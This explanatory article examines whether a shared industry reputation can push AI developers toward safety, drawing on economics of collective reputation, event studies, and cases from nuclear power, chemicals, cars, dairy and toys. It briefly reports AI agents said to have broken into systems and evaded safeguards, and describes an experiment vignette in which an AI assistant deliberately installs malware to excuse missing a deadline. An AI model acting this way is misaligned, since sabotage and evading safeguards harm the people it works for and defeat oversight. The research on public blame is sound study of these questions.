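# Shared industry reputation as a means of enforcing safety among AI developers

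## What a shared reputation is and how it could enforce safety

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation. Customers, investors and lawmakers cannot easily see how safely each company works, so a disaster at one lowers their opinion of the others too. If the companies know this, each has a selfish reason to be careful and to want its competitors to be careful. The idea is old in nuclear power and chemicals, and several writers applied it to artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026.

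The plainest statement of this idea comes from the American nuclear industry. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to make its plants safer. INPO's founding chairman recalled that the utilities realized an event at any American plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." A licensee here is a company with a government licence to run a reactor. Rees printed the remark in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, and Barnett and King (2008) quoted it in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, their study of accidents in the chemical industry.

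Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, applies the same image to AI in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another, in two senses. If one firm releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, its rivals may feel that they have to follow. And if one firm causes a large accident, the public may turn on the whole industry. He notes that public support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, although polls two years apart cannot show that one accident caused the whole fall. Racing makes firms less careful, so only the fear of shared disgrace could enforce safety in the way INPO's chairman had in mind.

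Other writers had made the comparison before him. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warned that a single large AI disaster could turn Americans against the technology, as reactor accidents had turned them against nuclear power. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, instead compared such a disaster to the destruction of the *Hindenburg*, which ended worldwide interest in airships; Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* repeated his warning in March 2026. Airship passengers could switch to aeroplanes, though, and it is less clear what AI users would switch to. By September, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had reportedly broken into computer systems and evaded safeguards. The heads of rival companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all called for slower development, according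 to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Collective reputation, commons and spillover

A *collective reputation* is what outsiders believe about a group's members because they cannot fully tell the members apart. The economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (working paper 1993, journal article 1996) was the first formal treatment of the idea. For Tirole, a group's reputation reflects its members' average past behaviour, and outsiders rely on it because they observe each member's own record imperfectly. One of his examples is a car buyer who judges a car by its brand without knowing the name of any worker, foreman or engineer behind it.

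In that example, the group is a company and the members are its staff. Management scholars later applied the idea to industries, where the members are companies. Tirole's car maker can dismiss a worker who damages the brand, and fear of dismissal keeps quality up. But an industry can seldom expel a company. Barnett and King point out that in many industries antitrust law forbids a central body to control and punish its members.

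King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that the firms in an industry share a *reputation commons* when one firm's conduct changes how observers judge another firm or the industry as a whole. As with a common fishery, every firm uses the shared reputation and any firm can damage it. Use doesn't deplete a reputation as fishing depletes a stock of fish, but a single careless firm may be enough to spoil it. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine producers, draws on the theory of public goods to argue that industry reputation is increasingly often a "weak link" good, one whose quality depends on the worst contributor. On that view, one reckless AI developer would leave ten careful ones with roughly the same reputation as its own.

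A *spillover* is any effect, good or bad, of one firm's failure on firms that did not fail. For instance, when contaminated spinach reached American shops, sales of all salad products fell, including those of firms whose produce was clean. A spillover that harms rivals because outsiders take the failure as evidence about them too is called a *contagion effect*, while one that helps rivals because customers or investors move to them from the failed firm is called a *competitive effect*.

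### The chain from disaster to caution

For a shared reputation to enforce safety, five things have to happen:

1. A failure becomes known.
2. Outsiders generalise the blame from the firm that failed to its industry.
3. A penalty reaches the other firms.
4. Firms foresee that penalty before any disaster has happened.
5. They take more care, or make others take more care, because of it.

The mechanism fails if any step fails. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, the whole sequence would happen only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The steps are surely not independent in practice, but the arithmetic shows why good evidence for one step does little by itself to show that the whole mechanism works.

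An accident can damage an industry's shared reputation only if it becomes public, and more harmful accidents get more publicity. Barnett and King searched newspapers and wire services for accidents at American chemical plants between 1980 and 2000. Fifteen of the accidents they could document caused no injuries or deaths, and these were too minor to move even the responsible company's share price. A near miss that a firm keeps to itself harms the firm even less. This matters in AI because a model may misbehave inside a developer's test system, and outsiders may learn of it only if the developer tells them.

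When one firm's failure becomes public, outsiders may blame only that firm, or they may think worse of its rivals too. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, an executive at Amoco, a rival oil company, complained that his firm now had to live with "the sins of our brothers". He said Amoco had been doing fine until the public lumped it in with Exxon. He had an interest in the matter, but his complaint describes how one firm's failure can damage its rivals' reputations.

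Blame also has to hurt the innocent firms, so it must reach people who can withhold money or permission from them. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. An insurance broker reported soon afterwards that underwriters were treating any operation involving chemicals as another Bphopal, even if it posed no danger to the public. Firms with no part in the leak therefore found insurance harder to buy. Campaigners can penalize firms more haphazardly. Protesters against working conditions in the coffee, shoe and clothing trades singled out Starbucks, Nike and the Kathie Lee Gifford clothing line, whose suppliers treated workers no worse than their rivals' suppliers did and sometimes better. Because the choice of target was nearly arbitrary, any firm in those trades could be targeted next.

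A penalty can deter developers only if they foresee it, so foresight is a separate step. There is some evidence of such foresight in the AI industry. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* summarises an Axios report that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers are privately rehearsing what would follow a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack that disrupts banking, electricity, water or the internet. Several insiders expected such an incident within six to twelve months, and expected it to turn an already sceptical public against AI and its best-known leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes OpenAI's reply that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not regard them as inevitable. The insiders are unnamed and their forecast may be wrong, but this step requires only that people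 in the industry expect a backlash after an incident, and some seem to.

It is much less certain that the belief makes anyone more careful. The preparations that Axios describes are largely for the aftermath, as executives want to be ready to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write a bill. This is a sensible response to a shared penalty, but it doesn't make models safer. Barnett and King note that an industry body can likewise help its members improve their safety, but can also lobby for them or pool their money for advertising. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) raises a further difficulty for frontier developers in particular. Trout, who works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, treats the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's reputation as a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each firm leave all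 of them worse off. A developer bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rivals, so it may prefer to *free ride*, enjoying the others' care without taking care itself.

### Liability, regulation and reputation

A company that causes a disaster may have to pay damages to the victims, and a regulator may fine it or take away its licence. These penalties can make a company careful, but they don't depend on a shared reputation, because they fall only on the company at fault. Its rivals pay nothing and may even gain its customers. When companies share a reputation, a disaster at one also harms those that did nothing wrong. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, the Tuck School of Business' account of King's research, describes how chemical companies all faced financial losses and tighter regulation after each accident, whoever was at fault.

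Liability is also limited by what the guilty firm can pay. Trout uses the usual legal term, *judgment-proof*, for a firm that lacks the assets to cover the harm it might cause. Such a firm has less reason to fear a lawsuit than the size of the harm would suggest. A loss of shared reputation can exceed the guilty firm's assets because it lowers the value of every company in the industry. But most of that loss falls on companies that did not make the fatal decision, so it can deter a reckless firm only to the extent that the others have some power over it.

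New rules for a whole industry are harder to classify. If lawmakers pass them because one firm's disaster has convinced them that all the firms are dangerous, the rules are a penalty on a shared reputation. But King, Lenox and Barnett noted that lawmakers may also choose one policy for many firms because it is easier to administer. American rules on water pollution often follow guidelines for each industry for this sort of reason. The Superfund programme, which pays to clean up toxic waste dumps, is closer to a penalty on shared reputation. The government could not establish which companies had filled the dumps, so it charged a fee to all chemical producers. A producer with a clean record pays the same whatever the motive, but the motive affects what it can do about the rule. Better information about each firm's safety might free careful firms from blame they share only because people can't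 tell which firms are safe, but it would not change a rule made for the regulator's convenience.

### How researchers measure a spillover

Much of the evidence on spillovers comes from share prices. An *event study* measures the effect of news by comparing a share's return around the event with the return that one would have expected without it. The part of the return that movements of the whole market do not explain is the *abnormal return*:

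abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Alpha is what the share tends to earn on a day when the market doesn't move, and beta is how strongly the share moves with the market. The researcher estimates both from a period before the event, uses them to calculate the abnormal return for each day around the event, and adds these up to get the *cumulative abnormal return*.

Suppose one AI developer has a disaster on Monday, and a rival has an alpha of 0.1% and a beta of 1.2. These figures are invented.

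| Day | Market return | Expected return of the rival | Actual return of the rival | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.0% | −1.1% | −3.0% | −1.9% |
| Tuesday | +0.5% | +0.7% | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Wednesday | +1.0% | +1.3% | +1.5% | +0.2% |
| Sum | +0.5% | +0.9% | −2.0% | −2.9% |

The rival's daily returns add up to a loss of 2.0%. Because the market was rising, the expected total was a gain of 0.9%. The estimated spillover is the difference, a loss of 2.9%, or $2.9 billion for a company worth $100 billion. This loss suggests contagion, whereas a positive difference would have suggested a competitive effect.

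The main judgement is how many days to count. Barnett and King estimated each share's normal behaviour over the 254 days before an accident, then counted from the day of the accident (or the next trading day, if the market had closed) to the fifth day after it. Too short a window misses news that arrives slowly, as the death toll at Bhopal did, while a longer one includes unrelated news. To keep out unrelated news, they also excluded fifteen accidents because the newspaper accounts mentioned other important events at the company, such as a change of leadership.

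Even with such care, the method is noisy. Barnett and King's models explained only between 1 and 2 percent of the variation in returns. They could find an average effect because they had 92 accidents and more than 30,000 observations of other firms' shares. There have not been 92 comparable AI disasters, and a fall in one company's share price over one week proves very little.

A share price also reflects only how much investors expect a company to earn. Researchers can't tell from it whether investors fear lost customers or new laws, a limitation that Barnett and King acknowledge. A change in the price combines the effects of contagion and competition. If investors expect a rival to lose $3 billion through public distrust and gain $3 billion from customers who switch, its abnormal return is zero, though both effects are large. A privately held AI developer has no abnormal return because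 its shares do not trade, so researchers have to look for the damage in its sales or in the price that investors pay at its next round of funding.

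## Why people blame a whole industry for one firm's failure

People can reasonably think worse of a whole industry after one firm's disaster, because outsiders know little about how each firm works and whatever went wrong at one may be common practice at the others. But people also lump firms together because they sell the same kind of product, and may then blame careful firms for faults those firms don't have. Evidence about a careful AI developer's own practices should persuade people who are reasoning from what they know, but it may do little to persuade people who treat all AI developers as the same.

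### Blame as inference

Shared blame arises when outsiders know a little about each firm and fill in the rest from what they know of the others. As Tirole pointed out, a group's reputation would play no role if outsiders saw everything its members did, because they would judge each member on its own record. If outsiders saw nothing, no member would have any incentive to protect the group's reputation.

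Suppose a careful firm has a 2% chance of a disaster in any year and a careless firm has a 20% chance. Observers can't tell which type a given firm is and think the two equally likely, so they estimate its risk at 11%, the average. If one firm then has a disaster, the probability that it is careless rises from 50% to about 91%, because careless firms are ten times as likely to have one. Observers' estimate of a second firm's risk now depends on how they think the two firms are related.

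| What observers believe about the firms | Risk at a second firm before the disaster | Risk at a second firm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All are of one type | 11% | 18.4% |
| Each firm's type is independent of the others | 11% | 11% |
| Either view could be right, with even odds | 11% | 14.7% |

If all firms are of the same type, the second firm is also careless with a probability of 10/11, and its risk is 10/11 × 20% + 1/11 × 2% = 18.4%. If the types are independent, the disaster is no evidence about the second firm, and its risk stays at 11%. Observers who consider these two views equally likely put the risk at the average, 14.7%. One disaster gives them no reason to favor either view, because the disaster had an 11% chance under both.

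A disaster at a second firm would make observers more confident that the firms are alike, because two disasters are more likely if all the firms are of one type (2.0%) than if their types are independent (1.2%). Observers would then put the risk at a third firm at 16.5%. A run of incidents at different companies can therefore do more than repeat the damage of the first, because it also persuades people that the companies resemble one another. This reasoning is fair. If the firms really are all of one type, 18.4% is the right estimate of the risk at the second firm after the first disaster, and a customer who avoids that firm is being sensible.

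How much an accident changes opinion also depends on how much people thought they knew beforehand. If observers had already been 99% sure that all the firms were careless, one more disaster would raise the predicted risk only from 19.8% to 20.0%. Barnett and King quote research on risk that makes a similar point. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. But a small mishap at a nuclear waste repository or a genetics laboratory can have immense consequences if people see it as a sign of worse to come. Few people understand how an AI model works, so a fairly small AI accident might change opinion a lot.

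People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a failure because they expect AI to resemble humans. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people assumed that tasks easy for humans are also easy for AI. A person who can't do a simple sum probably can't do a hard one, but an AI may fail at something simple and still perform well overall, so the participants inferred too much from failures on easy tasks. The experiments concerned performance, and it is only a guess that people misread safety failures in the same way. If they do, a silly mistake by one model could reduce trust in all developers more than it should.

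Tirole also worked out why a bad collective reputation can last. His main example is corruption, and it fits an industry better than his car maker does, because the group in it doesn't necessarily control who belongs. Some sellers never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat when it pays. A buyer has only some chance of discovering that a seller has cheated before. The buyer can offer valuable work, which goes badly wrong if the seller cheats, or safer work that is worth less. If *p* is the probability that the seller will behave honestly, the buyer offers the valuable work when

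*p* × (extra gain if the seller is honest) > (1 − *p*) × (extra loss if the seller cheats).

Suppose that cheating becomes unusually profitable for one period and all the opportunists cheat. Their bad records then make honesty less profitable than before, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but buyers can't tell that they are new and distrust them because of what older sellers did. If that distrust lasts long enough, honesty isn't profitable for the newcomers either, so they cheat too, and the next newcomers face the same distrust. In the published article, Tirole called this suffering from "an original sin of their elders". In his model, a short crackdown on cheating doesn't undo the damage, though he offered that asymmetry as an example and had no general proof of it.

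An AI company founded after a disaster might face some of the same suspicion as its predecessors. The analogy is loose because newcomers are stuck with an industry's bad reputation only if buyers can't tell they are new, and anyone can look up when a company was founded. Buyers would find it much harder to learn whether the company had kept its predecessors' habits.

### Blame as categorisation

A scandal at one brand may change people's opinion of a whole category, such as fast food, and everything in it, even if they haven't worked out which practices the firms share. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments showing that a scandal can damage beliefs about the product category and competing brands, but only under certain conditions. Research on restaurants and cars suggests what such conditions might be.

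How far blame spreads depends partly on how well people know the brand that failed. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment that paired the names of real restaurants with fictional outbreaks. An outbreak at McDonald's would make people hesitate to visit Wendy's, its direct competitor, but would have little effect on lesser-known chains such as Carl's Jr. and Hardee's. When a lesser-known chain had the outbreak, people became warier of its large and small competitors alike, and even of restaurants of a different style. Perhaps people have a distinct picture of McDonald's but see a chain they barely know as just another burger restaurant. If AI works the same way, blame for a disaster at an obscure start-up could spread further than blame for one at OpenAI.

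Research on car recalls complicates this. According to the American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017), negative talk was most likely to affect other brands when the brands were dominant in the market, came from the same country or shared a nameplate (the name under which a manufacturer sells a car). A 1% rise in concerns about a rival nameplate went with a loss of $3.8 million in monthly sales revenue. So a brand's fame doesn't reliably prevent its troubles from hurting other brands. The restaurant and car results agree more closely that blame spreads more easily between brands people already associate with each other.

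Yet similarity can also help a rival. In 2015 an outbreak of *E. coli* struck Chipotle, a chain of Mexican restaurants, in Seattle. *On the tip of the brain* used the outbreak as a natural experiment and found that when it was most on people's minds, reputations rose only for other Mexican restaurants close to a Chipotle. Customers apparently thought of these restaurants as the obvious alternative. The study's explanation is based on practices that set the failed firm apart from others in its industry. If outsiders can point to such a practice, they have a reason to blame the firm alone, and its closest rivals may benefit most.

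A rival must then decide whether to say anything. The American Marketing Association advises similar firms to avoid comparisons as soon as a competitor has a recall, and warns that advertising an apology may only draw more attention to the crisis. A denial could do the same. "Our salad is safe" may reassure a customer who was already worried about salad, but it could lead another to connect the two firms for the first time. Similarly, an AI developer that announces after a rival's disaster that its own agents would never break into a bank could prompt customers to wonder whether they might.

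### Experiments on blame and AI

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people who read about one AI's bad behaviour think worse of other AIs. They ran two online experiments in the United States, with 720 and 684 participants, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Each participant read a short story about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work, and managers scolded many of them for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant followed standard procedure, downloaded ordinary specialised software and did its job. The researchers randomly assigned both the version and whether the assistant was an AI or a human.

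Participants then rated the assistant and its group on three scales from 1 to 7. Six questions measured *negative moral agency*, or how likely the assistant or group was to do wrong, such as by breaking the law even if an authority figure told it not to. Another six measured *positive moral agency*, or how likely it was to do good, such as by saving someone at some risk to itself. The last six measured *moral patiency*, or how much it deserved moral concern, such as being treated with respect.

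The first experiment described an unnamed assistant, either "an AI-based chatbot assistant" or a human "personal assistant", and the groups rated were chatbot assistants and human personal assistants. The second named the assistant Ezal, which earlier testing had found to sound neither strongly human nor strongly artificial. Every participant in the second experiment rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table gives the average ratings of the group that the assistant in the story belonged to.

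| Group | Likely wrongdoing, ordinary story | Likely wrongdoing, sabotage story | Moral concern, ordinary story | Moral concern, sabotage story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 5.89 | 5.53 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 6.59 | 6.34 |

When the assistants were unnamed, the sabotage made participants think worse of both chatbots and human assistants. It accounted for 13% of the variation in ratings of expected wrongdoing that the experiment's other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.13). The effects on positive moral agency (0.06) and moral concern (0.02) were smaller. Expected wrongdoing rose somewhat more for chatbots than for human assistants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

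With Ezal, blame spread to AIs in general but not to humans in general. Expected wrongdoing rose by 1.10 points for AIs in general and by a statistically insignificant 0.10 for humans in general. The same sabotage raised the rating of the AI Ezal by 2.79 points, so the increase for AIs in general was roughly two-fifths as large. The difference between AIs and humans had an effect size of 0.04 for both kinds of moral agency and less than 0.01 for moral concern. These effects are modest, but they came from one short story about an invented office assistant.

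Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an out-group, a group they don't belong to, and tend to think the members of an out-group are all alike. They know far more about humans and see them as varied, so one bad human barely changes their view of the rest. This would also explain why blame did spread among human personal assistants, a narrow occupation whose members may seem much the same. But Manoli and colleagues did not test this explanation, and in the second experiment they changed several things at once by naming the assistant, widening the groups and asking participants to compare humans with AIs.

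The ratings also fit the account of blame as inference. Participants who read the ordinary story already rated humans at 4.05 for likely wrongdoing, compared with 2.51 for AIs. Sabotage by a human was therefore not very surprising, and it gave participants little reason to change their opinion of humans. Manoli and colleagues also note that people expect AIs to be more competent and less immoral than humans. The "double standard" in their title refers to how much opinions changed, since participants still thought AIs less likely to do wrong than humans even after reading about sabotage by an AI.

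Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found a similar pattern in public services. Governments use algorithms to allocate benefits and detect fraud, and these algorithms sometimes fail. Michigan's system, for example, wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total, people generalized more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one human official's failure to other officials. This effect, which Longoni and colleagues named *algorithmic transference*, also made people less inclined to apply for public services.

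Longoni and colleagues offer stronger evidence than Manoli and colleagues that the cause is that people see AI systems as alike. In a separate check, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human workers, and the averages were 1.86 out of 7 for algorithms and 5.34 for humans. Longoni and colleagues also measured how alike people thought the members of each group were, and tested whether drawing attention to differences between algorithms made the effect disappear. They point out that government agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to be much alike. People therefore seem to infer too much in this case.

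The two sets of studies don't agree completely. Manoli and colleagues found no reliable difference between chatbots and human assistants in their first experiment, though Longoni and colleagues would have predicted one. Participants in all these studies judged brief descriptions, and Manoli and colleagues did not check whether the change in attitudes lasted for weeks or months.

### From AI systems to AI companies

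These experiments measured attitudes to AI systems, whereas the argument about shared reputation concerns rival companies. A person could decide after Ezal's sabotage that all AIs are untrustworthy and still think that one developer supervises its AIs better than another. People may also blame a machine's owner for its failure. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. But Longoni and colleagues cite a finding that people respond less harshly to a brand scandal when an algorithm rather than a human caused the harm. These mixed findings make it hard to say how much people would blame the company that built an AI for its failure, let alone that company's rivals.

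Surveys often leave the same gap. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked about trust in "AI companies" as a single group. People who trusted these companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, so developers share an interest in being trusted. But the answers can't show whether people trust some developers more than others. The restaurant experiment suggests a better test, in which researchers describe a fictional disaster at OpenAI to some participants and at a little-known start-up to others, then ask both groups how much they trust Anthropic and Google.

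### What could separate AI developers

Barnett and King note that firms in an industry make close substitutes, so they tend to have similar characteristics and use similar processes. This seems especially true of frontier developers. They build language models by broadly similar methods, and researchers who move between them take their knowledge along. Outsiders would be right to think worse of every developer if a disaster came from a training method they all use, but would have less reason to if it came from a password that one company failed to protect.

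Most people will not know whether a failure was particular to one firm or reflects a problem across the industry, and the single word "AI" encourages them to guess that the companies are alike. In a blog post, *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, Trent (2026) argues that headlines rarely specify which company's model failed and under what conditions, and instead make general statements such as "AI agents go rogue". He gives no sources for his figures, but the habit he describes would encourage readers to blame the whole industry. By contrast, a headline about a Ford recall names Ford, and few readers conclude from it that cars in general are faulty.

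The most direct way for a developer to avoid blame for another firm's failure is to make its own safety record visible, since in Tirole's account collective reputation matters only to the extent that individual conduct is hidden. Publishing risks before anything goes wrong may also help. Barnett and King argue that people learn nothing new from an accident if they already understand how likely it is. A developer that has told the public how often its agents misbehave in tests may therefore lose less trust when one misbehaves outside testing. But this works only if the public believes the developer, which has an obvious interest in looking safe.

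Drawing on the economics of signalling, Barnett and King set out four conditions for a safety programme to distinguish good firms from bad ones. Membership must cost too much to be worthwhile for bad firms, but good firms must gain enough from joining to cover their costs. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members keep the rules. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish firms individually.

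A strict audit protects a firm's reputation from a rival's disaster much better than a lenient one. In the earlier example, where all firms are of one type, suppose the second firm has passed an audit. If 90% of careful firms and 20% of careless ones pass, observers put the second firm's risk at 5.3% before the first firm's disaster and 14.4% after it. This audit reassures observers in quiet times but does little once a rival has failed. If 95% of careful firms and only 1% of careless ones pass, the disaster raises the predicted risk from 2.2% to just 3.7%.

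Branding costs less than an audit, but a name alone is probably not enough to set a developer apart. Participants blamed AIs in general even when the one at fault was named Ezal. A well-known developer may be better protected, because millions of people have used its products and may have formed an opinion of it that a rival's disaster would not change. But even a well-known developer would find it awkward to advertise safety, because persuading customers that its models are less dangerous than a competitor's requires reminding them that such models can be dangerous.

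## When rivals lose from a firm's disaster and when they gain

After a disaster at one firm, its rivals can lose customers who now distrust the whole industry (contagion) and gain customers who leave that firm (competition). In some industries, rivals that had done nothing wrong lost more than half their exports, while in others they gained overall. The conditions that distinguish these cases are a better guide to AI than the average effect.

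### Two effects in one number

The net effect on rivals is the competitive effect minus the contagion effect. Suppose the failed firm had a share *m* of the market and loses a fraction *L* of its customers, and a fraction *k* of those customers move to rivals while the rest give up on the product. The rivals had the remaining 1 − *m* of the market, and distrust of the industry costs them a fraction *c* of their own customers. Their combined sales then change by

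*k* × *L* × *m* / (1 − *m*) − *c*.

In the table's invented example, the failed firm loses half its customers, 60% of those who leave switch to rivals, and the rivals lose 10% of their own sales because of distrust.

| Failed firm's share of the market | Rivals' gain from switching | Rivals' loss from distrust | Net change in rivals' sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.3% | −10% | −6.7% |
| 25% | +10% | −10% | 0 |
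| 40% | +20% | −10% | +10% |

Customers react the same way in all three rows, but a larger failed firm has more customers who might switch to its rivals. If nobody could switch (*k* = 0), the rivals would lose 10% whatever the size of the failed firm. Whether rivals gain or lose matters for safety because a developer that expects to profit from a competitor's disaster has little reason to help prevent it.

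Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give two examples from the stock market. In July 2020 the chip maker Intel disclosed long delays in its next manufacturing technology. Its shares fell sharply, and those of its competitor AMD rose because investors expected AMD to benefit. In June 2021 American regulators approved Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose along with Biogen's. The approval was evidence that regulators might accept Lilly's drug too, whereas Intel's delay was no evidence that AMD's chips would be late. Neither event was a safety disaster, but after a disaster investors also have to judge how much the news about one firm reveals about the others.

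Johannesson and colleagues, who are economic consultants, also describe a problem with event studies. Researchers often compare a share with an index of its own industry as well as with the whole market, but the industry index may itself react to the news. This is a severe problem for anyone looking for contagion, because if a disaster takes 3% off every share in an industry, the index falls by 3% too, and a rival that moves in line with it seems to have lost nothing.

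### What investors expected

Some of the earliest evidence on rivals comes from product recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, measured how share prices responded when firms recalled drugs and cars. According to Barnett and King's summary, a drug recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rival firms by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the recalling firm.

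The car result is peculiar. A Ford recall may be a sign that General Motors' cars have problems too, but it should be a stronger sign about Ford's. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and did not find a statistically significant fall in the recalling firms' share prices, though the other five recall studies listed in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) did. If it's uncertain that investors punished even the firm with the defective cars, the loss at General Motors is weak evidence of contagion. The 1% loss among drug makers is much smaller but more believable.

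After the accident at Three Mile Island, Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that a portfolio of all American electric utilities lost value, as Barnett and King also report. American households in 1979 could not choose their electricity supplier, so other utilities could not win customers from the owner of the damaged reactor, and there was almost no competitive effect to offset the contagion. Investors probably worried more about what regulators would do to other reactors than about customers. Because the portfolio included utilities with and without reactors, we can't tell from its average loss how closely investors matched the penalty to the risk.

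Rivals can lose even when customers are free to switch. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, an American painkiller, and seven people in the Chicago area died. Mitchell (1989), quoted by Barnett and King, concluded that firms in the over-the-counter drug industry lost $4.06 billion as a result. The poisoner could have opened any brand of capsule on a shop shelf, so competitors' capsules were no safer than Tylenol's. Every firm also faced the cost of tamper-resistant packaging.

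*Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) compared industries to find when each effect is larger. When a firm announced bankruptcy, its competitors' shares fell by 1% on average. They fell further if the industry had heavy debts, or if the competitors' share prices had usually moved with the bankrupt firm's. But competitors gained in industries with little debt where a few firms made most of the sales. Customers may not care about a bankruptcy at all, unlike a safety disaster, but in both cases a few strong competitors can gain by dividing up the failed firm's business.

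Air crashes are closer to the kind of disaster at issue. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, tested whether passengers respond to a crash by changing airline or by flying less. They compared rivals by how much their routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. A rival on the same routes can pick up nervous passengers, but an airline in another part of the country can't, although a general fear of flying would hurt both equally. They found signs of both responses in share prices, and rivals with more overlap did better. The general fear may not be large. Freedman and colleagues cite Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), who found that a crash had little or no effect on demand. That would fit the earlier point about train wrecks, since most people already know that aeroplanes occasionally crash.

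### What customers did

Sales records show more directly how buyers responded. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied the effect on the other German carmakers in the United States by comparing changes in sales between groups of carmakers and modelling how buyers choose among cars. By their estimate, the scandal reduced the value buyers put on these makers' cars by $2,057 on average and the makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

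A simple comparison between carmakers could exaggerate the damage. If Toyota won some of Volkswagen's customers, BMW would look worse next to Toyota even if nobody thought less of BMW. A model of buyers' choices can account for this switching. In an earlier version of their work, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Most of the decline came from damage to reputation, and buyers turning away from diesel added to it. The three makes also gained customers who abandoned Volkswagen, but this offset only part of the loss. Since the estimates changed between versions, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

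The Chinese dairy scandal of 2008 caused a larger spillover. Firms had sold milk and infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that can cause kidney stones. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined individual firms' export records with official inspection reports. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell 84% relative to the trend for Chinese industry. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, so they too lost more than half their expected export revenue.

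Government inspectors tested some of these firms and found nothing wrong, but the firms they cleared fared no better than firms they had never inspected. Chinese newspapers usually listed the contaminated firms but foreign newspapers usually didn't, so buyers abroad may not have known which firms to avoid. Bai and colleagues found that spillovers were smaller in countries where people were better informed about the firms involved, and that new firms suffered more than established ones.

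Freedman and colleagues could study the American toy recalls of 2007 in more detail, because they had sales by manufacturer, type of toy and brand. Regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, over 80% more than in 2006. In the version published in 2012, Freedman and colleagues count 212 and still find large losses across the industry. The great majority of the toy recalls concerned lead, and almost all of those toys came from China. Recalled toys leave the shops at once, and 78% of these were no longer in active sale anyway, so any later fall in sales must come from parents avoiding toys that had not been recalled.

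Manufacturers that had no recalls sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. This drop could include the effects of a weakening economy or changing tastes, because there is no unaffected group of toy makers for comparison. Freedman and colleagues argue against that explanation, noting that book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43% between 2006 and 2007. But the size of the drop depends on the method. Total Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys were 25% lower in 2007 than in 2006 after adjusting for toy sales early in each year, and only 13% lower without the adjustment.

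The penalty did not fall mainly on the manufacturers at fault. Mattel had twelve recalls, but its adjusted sales fell by 18%, compared with 25% for the whole market. Tomy had no recalls, but its sales fell by more than the average. Mattel sold many types of toy, so parents who avoided one type could buy another from the same company, perhaps without realising it. Tomy depended heavily on toy vehicles, as did RC2, which made some of the recalled toy trains.

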